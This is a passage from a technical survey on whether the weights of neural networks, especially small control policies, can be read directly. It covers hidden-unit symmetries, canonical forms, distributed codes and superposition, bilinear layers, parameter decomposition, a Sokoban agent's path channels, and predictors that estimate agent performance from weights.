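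The caption's statement that signs "can change freely during training" refers to weights drifting as the network learns, not to flips. If one weight drifts from 0.2 to −0.2 while the others stay the same, the network generally computes a different function. Because of this drift, a reader can't know a weight's sign before training. Flips make the sign of a single hidden weight a matter of convention even after training, but only in networks with tanh or a similar activation function. Reordering and rescaling the hidden units of a ReLU network never change the sign of a weight.

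There is one exception for ReLU, which comes from the identity max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives this example:

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) + max(0, −x₁ − 1) + max(0, −x₂ − 1) − 6

Reversing the sign of every incoming weight and hidden bias, and changing the final constant to −10, gives the same function. For example, both versions output −5 at (3, 0). This works because the three rows of incoming weights, each multiplied by its unit's outgoing weight, add up to zero.

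Ramakrishnan proves that, for networks with one hidden layer, this identity is the only source of equivalences beyond a few obvious ones. He also proves that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can always produce a network whose only equivalences are reorderings and rescalings. Exact cancellation should therefore be rare in trained networks, though near cancellation may not be. A layer of 128 units has about 3 × 10³⁸ subsets, so in a network with few inputs and outputs, some subsets probably come very close to cancelling.

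### When the function determines the weights

Two tanh networks that compute exactly the same function usually have the same hidden units, apart from order, scale and sign. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) trace the question of uniqueness back to Sussmann, who in 1992 gave conditions under which the smallest sigmoidal network for a function is unique. Fefferman and Markel proved a similar result for deep tanh networks in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*. Their theorem requires that no weight or bias is zero, that no two biases in a layer have the same size, and that certain ratios of weights are not simple fractions. Weights drawn at random almost always satisfy these conditions.

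ReLU networks are harder to analyse. In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) considered networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. For every such shape, they constructed a network whose function determines its weights up to order and scale, at least among networks without certain degenerate features. They did not show that trained networks have this property. Their result also excludes most policies, because these widen after the input. The CartPole network, for example, goes from 4 inputs to 128 units. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023) deals with networks whose layers are all at least as wide as the input, which is closer to the usual shape of a policy.

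Grillo and Montúfar have since extended this result to almost every network shape. If a ReLU network has at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer, there is a region of weight settings where the network's function determines the weights up to the order and scale of the hidden units. In that region, the number of independent ways to change the function equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. For a ReLU network of the same shape as the robot's MLP, that is 79,372 − 512 = 78,860, so rescaling accounts for less than 1% of the independent ways to change the weights.

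However, Grillo and Montúfar also found regions in which the function does not determine the weights, even though no smaller network of the same depth could compute it. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) explains that all redundancies in tanh networks come from changes within a single layer, whereas some in ReLU networks span at least three. Gegenfurtner and colleagues describe how this can happen. The point where a first-layer unit switches on affects the output only if some unit in the second hidden layer is active there. If the second layer is inactive wherever the first-layer unit switches, that unit's weights may be able to vary somewhat.

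*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) gives a practical method for recovering a network's weights by choosing inputs and observing only the outputs. A ReLU network is linear except where some unit switches on or off. For a unit in the first hidden layer, those switching points form a flat surface in the space of inputs, and the surface's equation gives the incoming weights up to scale and sign. A later unit's surface bends where it crosses an earlier unit's surface, and the size of the bend gives the weight between the two units. The method requires the surfaces of connected units to cross, among other conditions. In experiments, it recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

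Hidden units are therefore less arbitrary than one might infer from a number like 10¹⁰¹⁴. When the conditions hold, every network of the same shape that computes the function contains the same units, so a reader who works out what one of them responds to has learned something that the function determines. The theorems apply only to networks that compute exactly the same function, though. Two networks trained on CartPole may both balance the pole, but they will hardly ever compute identical scores for every possible observation, and the theorems don't limit how much their hidden units may differ.

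### Removing the symmetries before training

A fixed sparse mask removes most reorderings. If each unit in the first hidden layer connects to a different set of sensors, swapping two units would require connections that the mask doesn't allow, so each unit has to stay where it is. The same reasoning then applies to the next layer. In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) prove that no reordering remains if every unit in a layer has a different, nonempty set of incoming connections. Units with the same connections can still be swapped.

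Weights can still be rescaled under a mask that fixes some of them at zero. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights (a row) by λ and dividing its outgoing weights (a column) by λ leaves every zero at zero. This is why larger incoming weights in Swimmer NCAP could be offset by smaller outgoing ones, despite its fixed wiring.

Even a mask that rules out every exact swap may not fix each hidden unit's role. Bürgin and colleagues show this with four sensors that measure only two quantities. Sensor 1 measures the first quantity at full strength, and sensor 2 measures it at strength ε. Sensors 3 and 4 do the same for the second quantity. One hidden unit connects to sensors 1 and 4, and the other to sensors 2 and 3.

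With ε = 0.1, the unit on sensors 1 and 4 needs a weight of 1 to respond to the first quantity but a weight of 10 to respond to the second, and the reverse is true for the other unit. Either unit can do either job, but training that favours small weights will tend to assign the jobs the same way in every run. With ε = 1, both assignments need weights of the same size, so the mask no longer makes either one more likely. Robots with many correlated sensors could easily be in this position. Bürgin and colleagues conclude that masking alone shouldn't be expected to give each unit the same role in every run.

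Lim and colleagues broke the symmetry more forcefully by giving each unit its own pattern of untrainable connections, set to random values that were the same in every copy. These fixed weights had to be much larger than the trained ones to work. In one example, the fixed weights had a standard deviation of 1, compared with about 0.03 for the trained weights.

To test whether units had the same roles in separately trained copies of a network, they averaged the weights of two copies. If the unit at position 7 has a different role in each copy, the averaged unit performs neither role well. The table shows how much higher the averaged network's test loss was than the average test loss of the two originals. "Aligned" means that a program called Git Re-Basin reordered the hidden units of one ordinary network to match the other before averaging.

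| Network and task | Ordinary | Ordinary, aligned | Large fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, handwritten digits | 0.19 | about 0 | −0.01 |
| ResNet, small photographs | 3.29 | 2.04 | 0.93 |
| ResNet eight times as wide, small photographs | 2.64 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

The results suggest that the order of hidden units accounts for much of the difference between independently trained networks. But networks with large fixed weights often end up as far apart in their weights as ordinary ones do, so successful averaging doesn't mean that two copies have similar weight plots. Bürgin and colleagues give another reason for caution by proving that when the fixed weights in a ReLU layer are large enough, each unit switches on for nearly the same inputs in every copy. This alone makes averaging work, whatever values the trained weights take.

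They also prove that if the trained weights stay small compared with the fixed ones, the hidden units remain close to random mixtures of their inputs, and the network cannot represent some functions. A unit has a fixed meaning only if it has the same position in every copy and computes a known quantity. These units would meet the first condition, but a random mixture of sensor readings is hardly a known quantity.

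Lim and colleagues also trained neural networks to predict an image classifier's accuracy from its weights, using 10,000 ordinary classifiers and 10,000 with some weights fixed. A simple predictor that took the weights as one long list explained 33% of the variation in accuracy among ordinary classifiers and 59% among those with fixed weights. A predictor designed to ignore the order of units explained 86% and 94%, respectively. Unit order can't explain this second improvement, so the fixed weights must have helped in some other way, perhaps by constraining the units' scales.

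### Removing them after training

A reader can also deal with order and scale after training, by converting the weights to a canonical form. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, do this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output. For a unit with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight v, they compute r, the square root of the sum of the squares of w and b, and replace

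(w, b, v) with (w/r, b/r, rv)

They then sort the units by these numbers, like words in a dictionary. Networks A and B both become the same network, with rows (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71) and outgoing weights −3 and 2.83. The same steps work on deeper networks, one layer at a time. The result doesn't cover every equivalence, since Ramakrishnan's two networks would still have different canonical forms.

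This strengthens the earlier objection that someone inspecting a single robot doesn't need fixed meanings. Any one ordering of the hidden units is enough, and the other 10¹⁰¹⁴ list the same units in a different order.

A canonical form is less helpful for comparing trained copies. Suppose one copy has two units with normalised rows (0.01, 1.00) and (0, −1.00). Sorting puts the second row on top. If the next copy has −0.01 in place of 0.01, the order reverses, and the top row now responds to the opposite direction of x₂, although the networks are almost the same. Matching units between copies, as Git Re-Basin does, avoids these sudden jumps, though like sorting it doesn't give the units names. In Lim and colleagues' tests, matching removed nearly all of the difference between MLPs trained on digits, but less than 40% of it for the ResNet of ordinary width.

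### Summing over the hidden units

Another way around unnamed units is to add them up, so that only the named inputs and outputs remain. For a network with one hidden layer, the summed product for an input is

sum over all hidden units of (weight from the input to the unit) × (weight from the unit to the output)

CRAN, the package archive for the R programming language, hosts software for two versions of this idea. Olden's version keeps the signs of the weights, while Garson's uses only their sizes and gives each input a relative importance between zero and one, with no direction.

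In network A, the signed sum is 1 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 2 for x₁ and −1 × 2 + 3 × (−1) = −5 for x₂. Network B gives the same two numbers. Reordering the hidden units only changes the order of the terms. Rescaling a unit cancels within each product, as does flipping its sign in a tanh network. The signed sum therefore avoids all the ambiguity described so far without needing a canonical form.

Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, compared measures of this kind on simulated data. A very small network is enough to show how the signed sum can fail:

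y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The incoming weights are 1 and −1 and both outgoing weights are 1, so the signed sum is 1 − 1 = 0, even though y is the absolute value of x and so depends entirely on x. A controller that brakes harder the further a cart is from the centre, on either side, could work this way. If the outgoing weights are 1 and −1 instead, the network computes y = x, which has a slope of 1, but the signed sum is 2.

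Both errors occur because the signed sum is the slope the network would have if every ReLU unit were active at once, and here only one unit is ever active at a time. Ramakrishnan's example also has a signed sum of zero for both inputs, although its output depends on both. For tanh units with zero biases, the sum gives the exact slope when all inputs are zero and becomes less accurate away from that point. Garson's version would detect the input's effect in the braking example, but it could not show that the response is the same on both sides.

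### Testing readers on equivalent weights

A weight reader that can identify what a network computes should give the same answer after someone reorders or rescales the hidden units. Cha and colleagues used this as a test in November 2026. They studied neural fields, small networks that each store one image by mapping the coordinates of a point to the image's value there. The reader has to identify what the image shows. Neural fields are not policies, but researchers can make hundreds of them and know the correct answer for each.

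The main experiment used 480 fields, each storing one of six kinds of shape in a network with 32 hidden ReLU units and 129 parameters. The researchers shuffled the units, multiplied each one's incoming weights by a random power of two between 1/16 and 16, and divided its outgoing weight by the same number. The table shows each reader's accuracy on 120 test fields, where guessing would score about 17%.

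| Reader | Original weights | Equivalent weights |
|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics of the weights | 96.7% | 24.2% |
| Neural network that ignores the order of units | 96.7% | 20.0% |
| Summary statistics after normalising scale | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Full list of weights in canonical form | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| Outputs at 81 points, without the weights | 100% | 100% |

The reader based on summary statistics had seemed excellent, but 87 of its 116 correct answers became wrong, and none of its wrong answers became right. Rescaling must be largely responsible, because the reader that ignores the order of hidden units did no better. Both readers had apparently learned to depend on the scales that training happens to produce. Normalisation completely fixed the problem for the summary-statistics reader, so the weights did contain the information.

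The canonical list was just as stable but much less accurate. A canonical form guarantees only that equivalent networks get the same answer, which can still be wrong.

Stable accuracy doesn't prove that a reader is unaffected by these changes. The researchers tested a published reader on 10,000 fields that store photographs and use a sine activation function, which allows sign flips just as tanh does. Flipping signs changed 10.5% of the reader's answers, but its accuracy rose by only 0.1 percentage points because the newly right answers only slightly outnumbered the newly wrong ones.

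Cha and colleagues also gave the numerical weights of 60 shape fields to two language models, Astra and Sol. For each field, each model answered three times from the original weights and three times from an equivalent set, for a total of 720 answers. With the equivalent weights, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 81.1% for Astra and from 86.7% to 79.4% for Sol. These drops are far smaller than those of the trained readers that relied on scale. Perhaps the language models partly worked out the function from the numbers, though the experiment doesn't show how they reached their answers.

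Language models can also give different answers to the same question, which makes the drops in accuracy harder to interpret. Two of Astra's answers to the original weights disagreed 13.3% of the time, while an answer to the original weights and an answer to the equivalent set disagreed 15.7% of the time. For Sol, the figures were 16.7% and 20.9%. The intervals for the drops in accuracy exclude zero, but a test for a change in the overall pattern of answers was not significant for either model (p = 0.162). Only 9 fields for Astra and 13 for Sol contributed to that test, so it could easily have missed a real change.

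Every shape field has a single hidden layer, so success on them is little evidence of whether anyone could read the matrix between two hidden layers.

Even with one hidden layer, removing the ambiguity in the units' order and scale may not be enough to make a network readable. In another experiment, fields with 64 hidden units stored handwritten digits. Cha and colleagues trained a reader on the hidden units' activity in canonical form, together with the outgoing weights and the output bias, and it recognised 38.7% of the digits. They then multiplied each unit's activity by its outgoing weight, added the results and the bias, and gave the resulting image values to a reader of outputs, which recognised 81.5%. The first reader already had all the information needed to compute these values. The two readers' inputs differed in size, so the comparison isn't perfectly even, but order and scale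 can't explain the gap because the canonical form had already fixed both.

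## Hidden units that share the work

A canonical form fixes the order and scale of the hidden units, but a unit may still contribute to several functions and share them with other units. This may be why the digit reader did much better after Cha and colleagues added up the hidden units for it.

### Distributed codes

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrast two ways for a network to store items. In a local code, each item has its own unit, while in a distributed code, each item is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many items. Every connection in a distributed code then helps to store many patterns, so no single place holds a particular pattern.

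A controller can store its quantities in the same way. Suppose p is the pole's lean and q is the cart's drift, both scaled to run from −1 to 1. Two ReLU units compute

h₁ = max(0, p + q + 2)

h₂ = max(0, p − q + 2)

The constant 2 keeps both sums at or above zero, so ReLU never changes anything. Neither unit stands for p or for q, but the pair contains both: h₁ + h₂ is 2p + 4, and h₁ − h₂ is 2q. A motor that should receive 3p + q can get it from

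2h₁ + h₂ − 6 = 3p + q

The weights of 2 and 1 are not the responses to the lean and the drift, respectively. To double the response to p without changing the response to q, a designer would have to change both weights, to 3.5 and 2.5, and the constant to −12.

A reader could still work this out, because the columns of the first matrix have names. A second hidden layer takes that help away. Suppose it should carry r = 4p and s = 2q, and also stores them as a sum and a difference. Its two units then compute 3h₁ + h₂ and h₁ + 3h₂, which equal r + s + 8 and r − s + 8. Two separate effects have become four weights, each joining one unnamed mixture to another. Other effects give other weights:

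| Effect of p on r | Effect of q on s | Weights into unit 1 | Weights into unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| 4 | 4 | (4, 0) | (0, 4) |
| 4 | −4 | (0, 4) | (4, 0) |

When both effects are 4, the weight plot looks sparse, but each nonzero weight still combines p and q. When the effects are 4 and −4, none of the weights is negative, even though one of the effects is.

A canonical form doesn't remove this mixing, because taking sums and differences of ReLU units generally changes which inputs get blocked and so isn't one of the symmetries. In this example no unit ever switches off, so a reader could multiply the matrices together, starting from the named inputs. But in trained policies, units switch on and off constantly, as they did in Wabartha and Pineau's simulated cheetah.

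### Superposition

A network can also store more features than it has units, where a feature is any quantity that the network's computation uses. Researchers call this superposition. Take two units whose outputs can be negative, and give three features these patterns of activity:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87)

To recover a feature, a later unit multiplies each of the two outputs by the matching number in the feature's pattern, adds the results and applies ReLU. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative sums into zero, so the output is exactly right for all three features. If the first and second features are both present at strength 1, each comes out as 0.5 instead of 1.

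Superposition therefore works well for features that rarely occur together, such as particular words in a text. The pole's angle and the cart's position both have a value at every time step, so superposition may be less useful in small controllers. It may be more useful in a robot that must handle many rare events, such as one particular foot slipping.

### Dense networks that people have read

Distributed codes do not make reading impossible, since researchers have interpreted the hidden units of dense networks from the start. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) interpreted two trained networks from their weights in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, the paper that made the standard training method widely known.

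The smaller one has six inputs, each on or off, and two hidden units. Its output should be on when the six inputs are symmetrical about the middle. One hidden unit has the incoming weights

14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6, −14.2

and the other has nearly the same weights with opposite signs. Weights at mirrored positions cancel, so a symmetrical pattern gives both units a total of zero. Both have a negative bias and stay off, and the output's positive bias turns it on. The sizes are roughly in the ratio 4 : 1 : 2, which gives each of the eight possible patterns in the first half a different sum. Only the mirror image can cancel it. Any other pattern switches on one of the two hidden units, and that unit suppresses the output.

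This explanation covers all 64 possible inputs, so a reader can predict every output without running the network. The two hidden units share the work, since one responds to positive imbalances and the other to negative ones, but this is easy to see with only two units.

The larger network takes a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", and should output the right relatives. The people come from two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. Each of the 24 people has an input unit, and these connect to six hidden units. Rumelhart and colleagues plot the weights with each English person above the matching Italian, and interpret three of the six units. Unit 1 separates the English from the Italians, unit 2 encodes generation, and unit 6 encodes the branch of the family.

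None of these features appears in the input, which has a separate unit for each person. The network represents each of the 24 people as a pattern over six units, so its code for people is distributed, but nationality and generation come close to having a unit each. Whether a code counts as distributed therefore depends on which quantities the reader looks for, and a reader who doesn't think of the right ones may see only a mixture.

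Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, adds that none of the six units encodes a person's sex, which surprised him at first. His explanation is that words like "aunt" already determine the sex of the answer, so the network doesn't need to encode the sex of the person in the question.

Hinton also shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update to make the weights easier to interpret. A weight that does little for accuracy shrinks toward zero, so the final sizes indicate how useful the weights are. But the shrinking also sometimes led two units to split one job, each learning nearly the same weights at half the size a single unit would need. This happens because the shrinking amounts to a penalty on squared weights, and the penalty is 4 for one weight of 2 but only 2 in total for two weights of 1.

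The family-tree network has three hidden layers, and both papers interpret only units that connect directly to the named inputs. Of its 576 weights, 216 run between hidden layers, and neither paper says what any of those do.

### A driving network and a backgammon network

ALVINN steered a converted van along roads. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a network with 1,217 inputs: a camera image of 30 by 32 points, a laser range-finder image of 8 by 32, and one unit for whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These connect to 29 hidden units, which connect to 45 output units for steering directions and one for the road's brightness. The network has 36,627 weights, not counting biases, more than twice as many as the CartPole network.

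Pomerleau shows every weight into and out of one typical hidden unit, from a network trained on roads of a single width. He interprets the unit as a filter for two light-coloured roads, one slightly left of centre and one slightly right. The camera weights match two bright roads, and the range-finder weights are negative in the middle, where an obstacle would mean there is no road. The outgoing weights favour two groups of directions, a slight left turn and a slight right turn. Together, these weights support his interpretation better than the camera weights would alone.

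Reading this unit's weights is not enough to tell where the van will go, because the unit favours two directions at once and other hidden units determine which one the van takes. Training on roads of varied width produced a different kind of unit. Pomerleau's example detects only the left edge of a dark road, and it favours a wide range of directions because the centre of the road also depends on the road's width. Units that detect the right edge have to narrow that range.

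The range-finder weights were small, which suggested that the range finder mattered little for following a road. To test this, Pomerleau replaced its image with a constant one showing no obstacles, and the driving did not get noticeably worse.

*Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* describes the work behind TD-Gammon, in which Tesauro trained networks to play backgammon by having them play against themselves. The network estimates White's chance of winning, and the program picks the move with the best estimate for the side to play. The network is therefore a value network rather than a policy network, though it has the same dense layers. It has one hidden layer of at most 40 units, and its inputs count the pieces at each of the 24 points on the board.

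Tesauro plots the incoming weights of two hidden units from the best network. In the first unit, the weights on Black's pieces are negative and grow steadily along the board, as they would need to for the unit to add up how far the pieces still have to travel. The unit also has a positive weight for finished black pieces and a negative one for finished white pieces. Tesauro concludes that it appears to measure Black's lead in the race. The second unit has positive weights for Black's strong points near home, for captured white pieces and for exposed white pieces. He interprets it as detecting a successful attack by Black.

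He claims only that a knowledgeable backgammon player can interpret some of the structure. The plot also leaves out the outgoing weights, so it does not show whether either unit raises or lowers the estimate.

### What made these networks readable

ALVINN and the backgammon network each have a single hidden layer, so every hidden unit connects directly to named inputs and outputs. In the family-tree network, the interpreted units connect directly to named inputs, but not to named outputs. None of these readings involved interpreting a weight matrix between two hidden layers.

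The order of the inputs also helped make the weights readable. A hidden unit in ALVINN has 1,217 incoming weights, far too many to read one by one, but a person can see a road in them because neighbouring weights belong to neighbouring points of the image. Shuffling the image points and their weights together would leave the network's driving unchanged but make the weights look like noise. A robot's 40 joint and foot readings have much less visual order.

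The researchers also chose which units to show. Pomerleau shows one from each of two networks and Tesauro shows two, so we can't tell from these examples how many of the other units would have made sense. No one checked whether a second reader who didn't know the training task would have interpreted the units the same way.

These examples are evidence against the idea that hidden units in dense networks are unreadable in general, but they are consistent with the narrower claim about weights between hidden layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) notes that early readings of this kind assumed a network's natural parts are its individual weights. Later methods look for other parts instead.

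### Bilinear layers

One approach is to change the network so that linear algebra can take it apart. A bilinear layer has two weight matrices, W and V, and no ReLU or tanh. It multiplies their results unit by unit:

h = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. Each hidden unit is therefore a sum of products of pairs of inputs. For any chosen output, a reader can add up the hidden units, weighted by their connections to that output, and obtain one symmetric matrix of weights on pairs of inputs. Such a matrix always splits into separate patterns:

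output = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

Each eigenvector v is a pattern over the inputs. Its eigenvalue λ gives the strength and sign of the pattern's effect on the output, and the patterns don't interact.

Suppose a unit has the row (1, 1) in W and (1, −1) in V. It computes (p + q)(p − q) = p² − q². The eigenvectors are (1, 0) with eigenvalue 1 and (0, 1) with eigenvalue −1. The decomposition separates p and q without any data, even though both rows mix them. Like Olden's signed sum, it adds up the hidden units to leave only inputs and outputs, but here the result is exact for every input.

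*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) applied this to classifiers of handwritten digits. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive patterns detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were large, and keeping just a handful of patterns hardly changed the accuracy. Although no single hidden unit in the network has a fixed meaning, the strongest patterns come close to having one. They were much the same in separately trained copies, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 means identical.

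The patterns were less clear in classifiers trained without added noise, where they picked out stray pixels near the edges of the image. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on bilinear layers, likewise found that noise and weight decay made the features easier to interpret.

Pearce and colleagues also tried a puzzle whose answer was already public. A classifier had learned to answer "true" for images similar to one secret picture of a 1, or to its negative. Earlier researchers had worked out this rule with the help of the training images and a hint. In a bilinear network trained on the same rule, a single eigenvector showed the secret picture. However, the method does not work on the original ReLU network.

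Squares also cause a problem for control policies. They are the same for x and −x, so a single bilinear layer without biases responds identically to a pole leaning left and a pole leaning right. Biases fix this by adding linear terms, which the decomposition can include.

### Bilinear layers in a maze

In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) trained bilinear agents on four simple video games, including one in which a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. The agents did about as well as ReLU agents with a similar design, and sometimes better.

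The outputs of the last layer are named actions, so the researchers could decompose that layer from its weights alone. When they kept only the strongest eigenvector for each action, the mouse still solved nearly every maze. But the inputs to this layer are unnamed features from earlier layers, so although the weights show the one pattern that matters for each action, they don't show what in the maze produces it.

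The researchers needed data to find out how the network detects cheese. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a quantity from a layer's activity, on 2,000 mazes with cheese at one particular spot and 2,000 without. They then decomposed the layer before the probe, using the probe as the output. The strongest component gave two filters that together locate the cheese. One is most active at the cheese, and the other suppresses the first filter's response elsewhere. This component explains only 30% of the variance in the probe's weights, and reaching 90% takes 16 components.

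Solving the maze is also a lenient test. When Oozeer and colleagues disabled the whole last convolutional layer, the mouse still found the cheese but took more steps. So if an agent still succeeds with most of a layer disabled, that doesn't prove that the remaining part explains its normal behaviour.

### Splitting ordinary weights into parts

Parameter decomposition works on networks that already exist. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices and looks for a sum in which each part does one job. The matrix from the earlier example, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), is the sum of two parts:

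| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Part that carries p | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Part that carries q | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Sum | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |

When q is zero, h₁ and h₂ are equal and the second part contributes nothing, so deleting it would make no difference for that input.

Singular value decomposition finds this split from the weights alone, but only because the two effects, 4 and 2, differ in size. If both were 4, the matrix would have rows (4, 0) and (0, 4), and infinitely many splits would be equally good. Data can then identify the right split, because inputs on which p varies and q stays at zero show which part is idle. Singular value decomposition also never gives more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can't separate features in superposition.

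Parameter decomposition therefore learns the split from data. The parts must add up to the original weights, and the network should need as few of them as possible for each input. The first version stored every part as a full copy of the network's parameters, which took a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the memory needed by making each part from one pattern of incoming weights and one of outgoing weights.

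In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested each split more strictly. If a part is unnecessary for an input, deleting it along with any combination of other unnecessary parts should do no harm. Earlier training tried random combinations, while theirs searches for the combination that does the most damage. They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. In one attention layer, a part that responds to some linking verbs, such as "is", works with another part to detect "it" followed by such a verb. They also used the parts to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

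The result describes the weights, but finding the parts requires data, and learning what activates them requires more. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) justifies this effort on the grounds that methods that study only activity have not produced an agreed way to divide a model into reusable mechanisms.

The method in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) needs much less data, and one version needs none. It approximates a dense matrix W by the product of two matrices, A and B, whose entries are mostly zero. Each unit between A and B has only a few incoming and outgoing connections, so the method adds some of the advantages of sparse wiring after training.

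The version without data keeps AB as close as possible to W, while the usual version keeps the layer's outputs close on a sample of text. With 75% of the connections removed, the version without data had a relative error of 0.366 in the weights, against 0.415 for the usual version, but the usual version changed the model's predictions less. AB can therefore be further from W and still preserve the model's behavior better, because some directions in the matrix rarely matter in use.

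The units' names still come from what activates them. Yan and colleagues looked at the 20 passages that most strongly activated each of six units involved in comparing numbers, and four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. They also found that units interact through the activation function, and warn against assuming that each unit is independent or has a single meaning. Both this study and the one by Bushnaq and colleagues examined language models rather than controllers.

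### An agent that plans in Sokoban

The most detailed reading of a large policy network also combines data and weights. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network has three main layers with 32 channels each. A channel is a grid of activity with one value for every square of the board. A small set of weights called a kernel connects one channel to another in the same way at every square.

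They started with the channels' activity and inspected all 96 channels by hand. In 20 of them, activity on a square means that a box there will later move in a particular direction. Another 10 do the same for the player, and 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 "path channels" because together these channels hold the plan. They found no clear meaning for 21 channels.

Several experiments support the labels. When the researchers erased the memory of the path channels at each step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. They also changed the agent's action 86.3% of the time by changing the activity in box channels.

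Once the researchers had named the channels, they could read the weights between them. Some kernels extend a path by one square in the channel's own direction, forward from a box or backward from a target. Others extend the path around a corner, but their weights are smaller, which makes the agent favor straight paths. Negative weights between channels for different directions let the stronger plan on a square suppress the weaker one. When the researchers removed the kernels between the "down" and "right" box channels, two equally good plans stayed active together, as this reading predicts.

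They also edited the weights to change what the agent can do. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Multiplying the path-extending kernels by 1.4 helped it hold longer plans together, and it solved a 40-by-40 level.

The researchers could interpret one group of weights without labels from activity. The first layers, which process the image, have no activation function between them, so their individual weights mix colours and positions arbitrarily. The researchers multiplied these layers' matrices together with the next one to get kernels that map the image's red, green and blue directly to the named box channels. As in the p and q example, this works because no ReLU comes between the matrices.

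Bhattasali and colleagues describe weights like the kernels between hidden channels as difficult to interpret in a caption, but here people interpreted many of them. It helped that each kernel covers only three by three squares, that its positions correspond to positions on the board, and that the network reuses it everywhere. A dense robot controller has none of these properties. The clearest pictures are averages over many kernels, and some individual kernels are shifted or have an extra square or two. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of kernels in four more trained networks, after automatically labelling those networks' channels from recorded activity.

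## Tests of whether dense policy weights can be read

Taufeeque and colleagues used recorded activity to name the Sokoban agent's channels before they interpreted the weights connecting those channels. In a stricter test, the reader gets only the weights and must answer a question about the network. Researchers have tried this with models trained for the task on many networks with known answers, and with general language models that received the weights as printed numbers.

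### Predicting how well an agent generalises

In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict how well an agent would play levels it had never seen. The agents were MLPs trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Some had to cross a small walled grid (Minigrid), and others to reach a coin in a platform game (Coinrun). Each agent's score was its average reward over 1,000 new grids or 500 new platform levels.

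One predictor received the weights as an array, much as an image model receives pixels. The other received a few statistics for each layer, such as the variance, minimum and maximum of its weights. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

| What the predictor received | Minigrid | Coinrun |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, as an array | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Statistics for each layer | 0.89 | 0.57 |

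A correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation between agents. The Minigrid result is much stronger, but Moulin and colleagues trained each of those agents on a single grid to get a wide spread of scores, which makes the scores easier to predict.

Average reward summarises closed-loop behaviour, the hardest to predict of the three grades of reading described earlier. Yet the statistics contain almost no information about how the agent works. Randomly shuffling the weights within each layer would leave the variance and the extremes unchanged, so the predictor would give the shuffled agent the same score, although that agent would almost certainly play badly. Predicting a property of a network is therefore a weaker achievement than explaining its mechanism, and this predictor doesn't predict what the agent would do in any particular state.

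Moulin and colleagues also added the predicted score to PPO's training objective. On both tasks, 30 agents trained this way did better on new levels, on average, than 30 trained with standard PPO. An ordinary penalty on large weights might have had a similar effect, but they didn't compare the two.

Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, ran a test similar to this shuffling on image classifiers. Each of 60,000 classifiers had learned to recognise one of 1,000 kinds of object, and a trained reader had to name the kind from the weights. The right kind was among the reader's top ten guesses 47% of the time. Adding copies of the classifiers with properly reordered hidden units to the reader's training data raised this to 86%.

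Atkinson then scrambled layers by moving hidden units without moving all of their weights, which breaks a classifier but leaves the statistics of its weights unchanged. With one layer scrambled, the reader did worse but still far better than chance, and its accuracy kept falling as Atkinson scrambled more layers. So the reader used both the arrangement of the weights and their overall statistics. It also did poorly when the task changed slightly. For classifiers trained on two kinds of object, its top two guesses were both right only 1.4% of the time.

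### Simulating a network and diagnosing it

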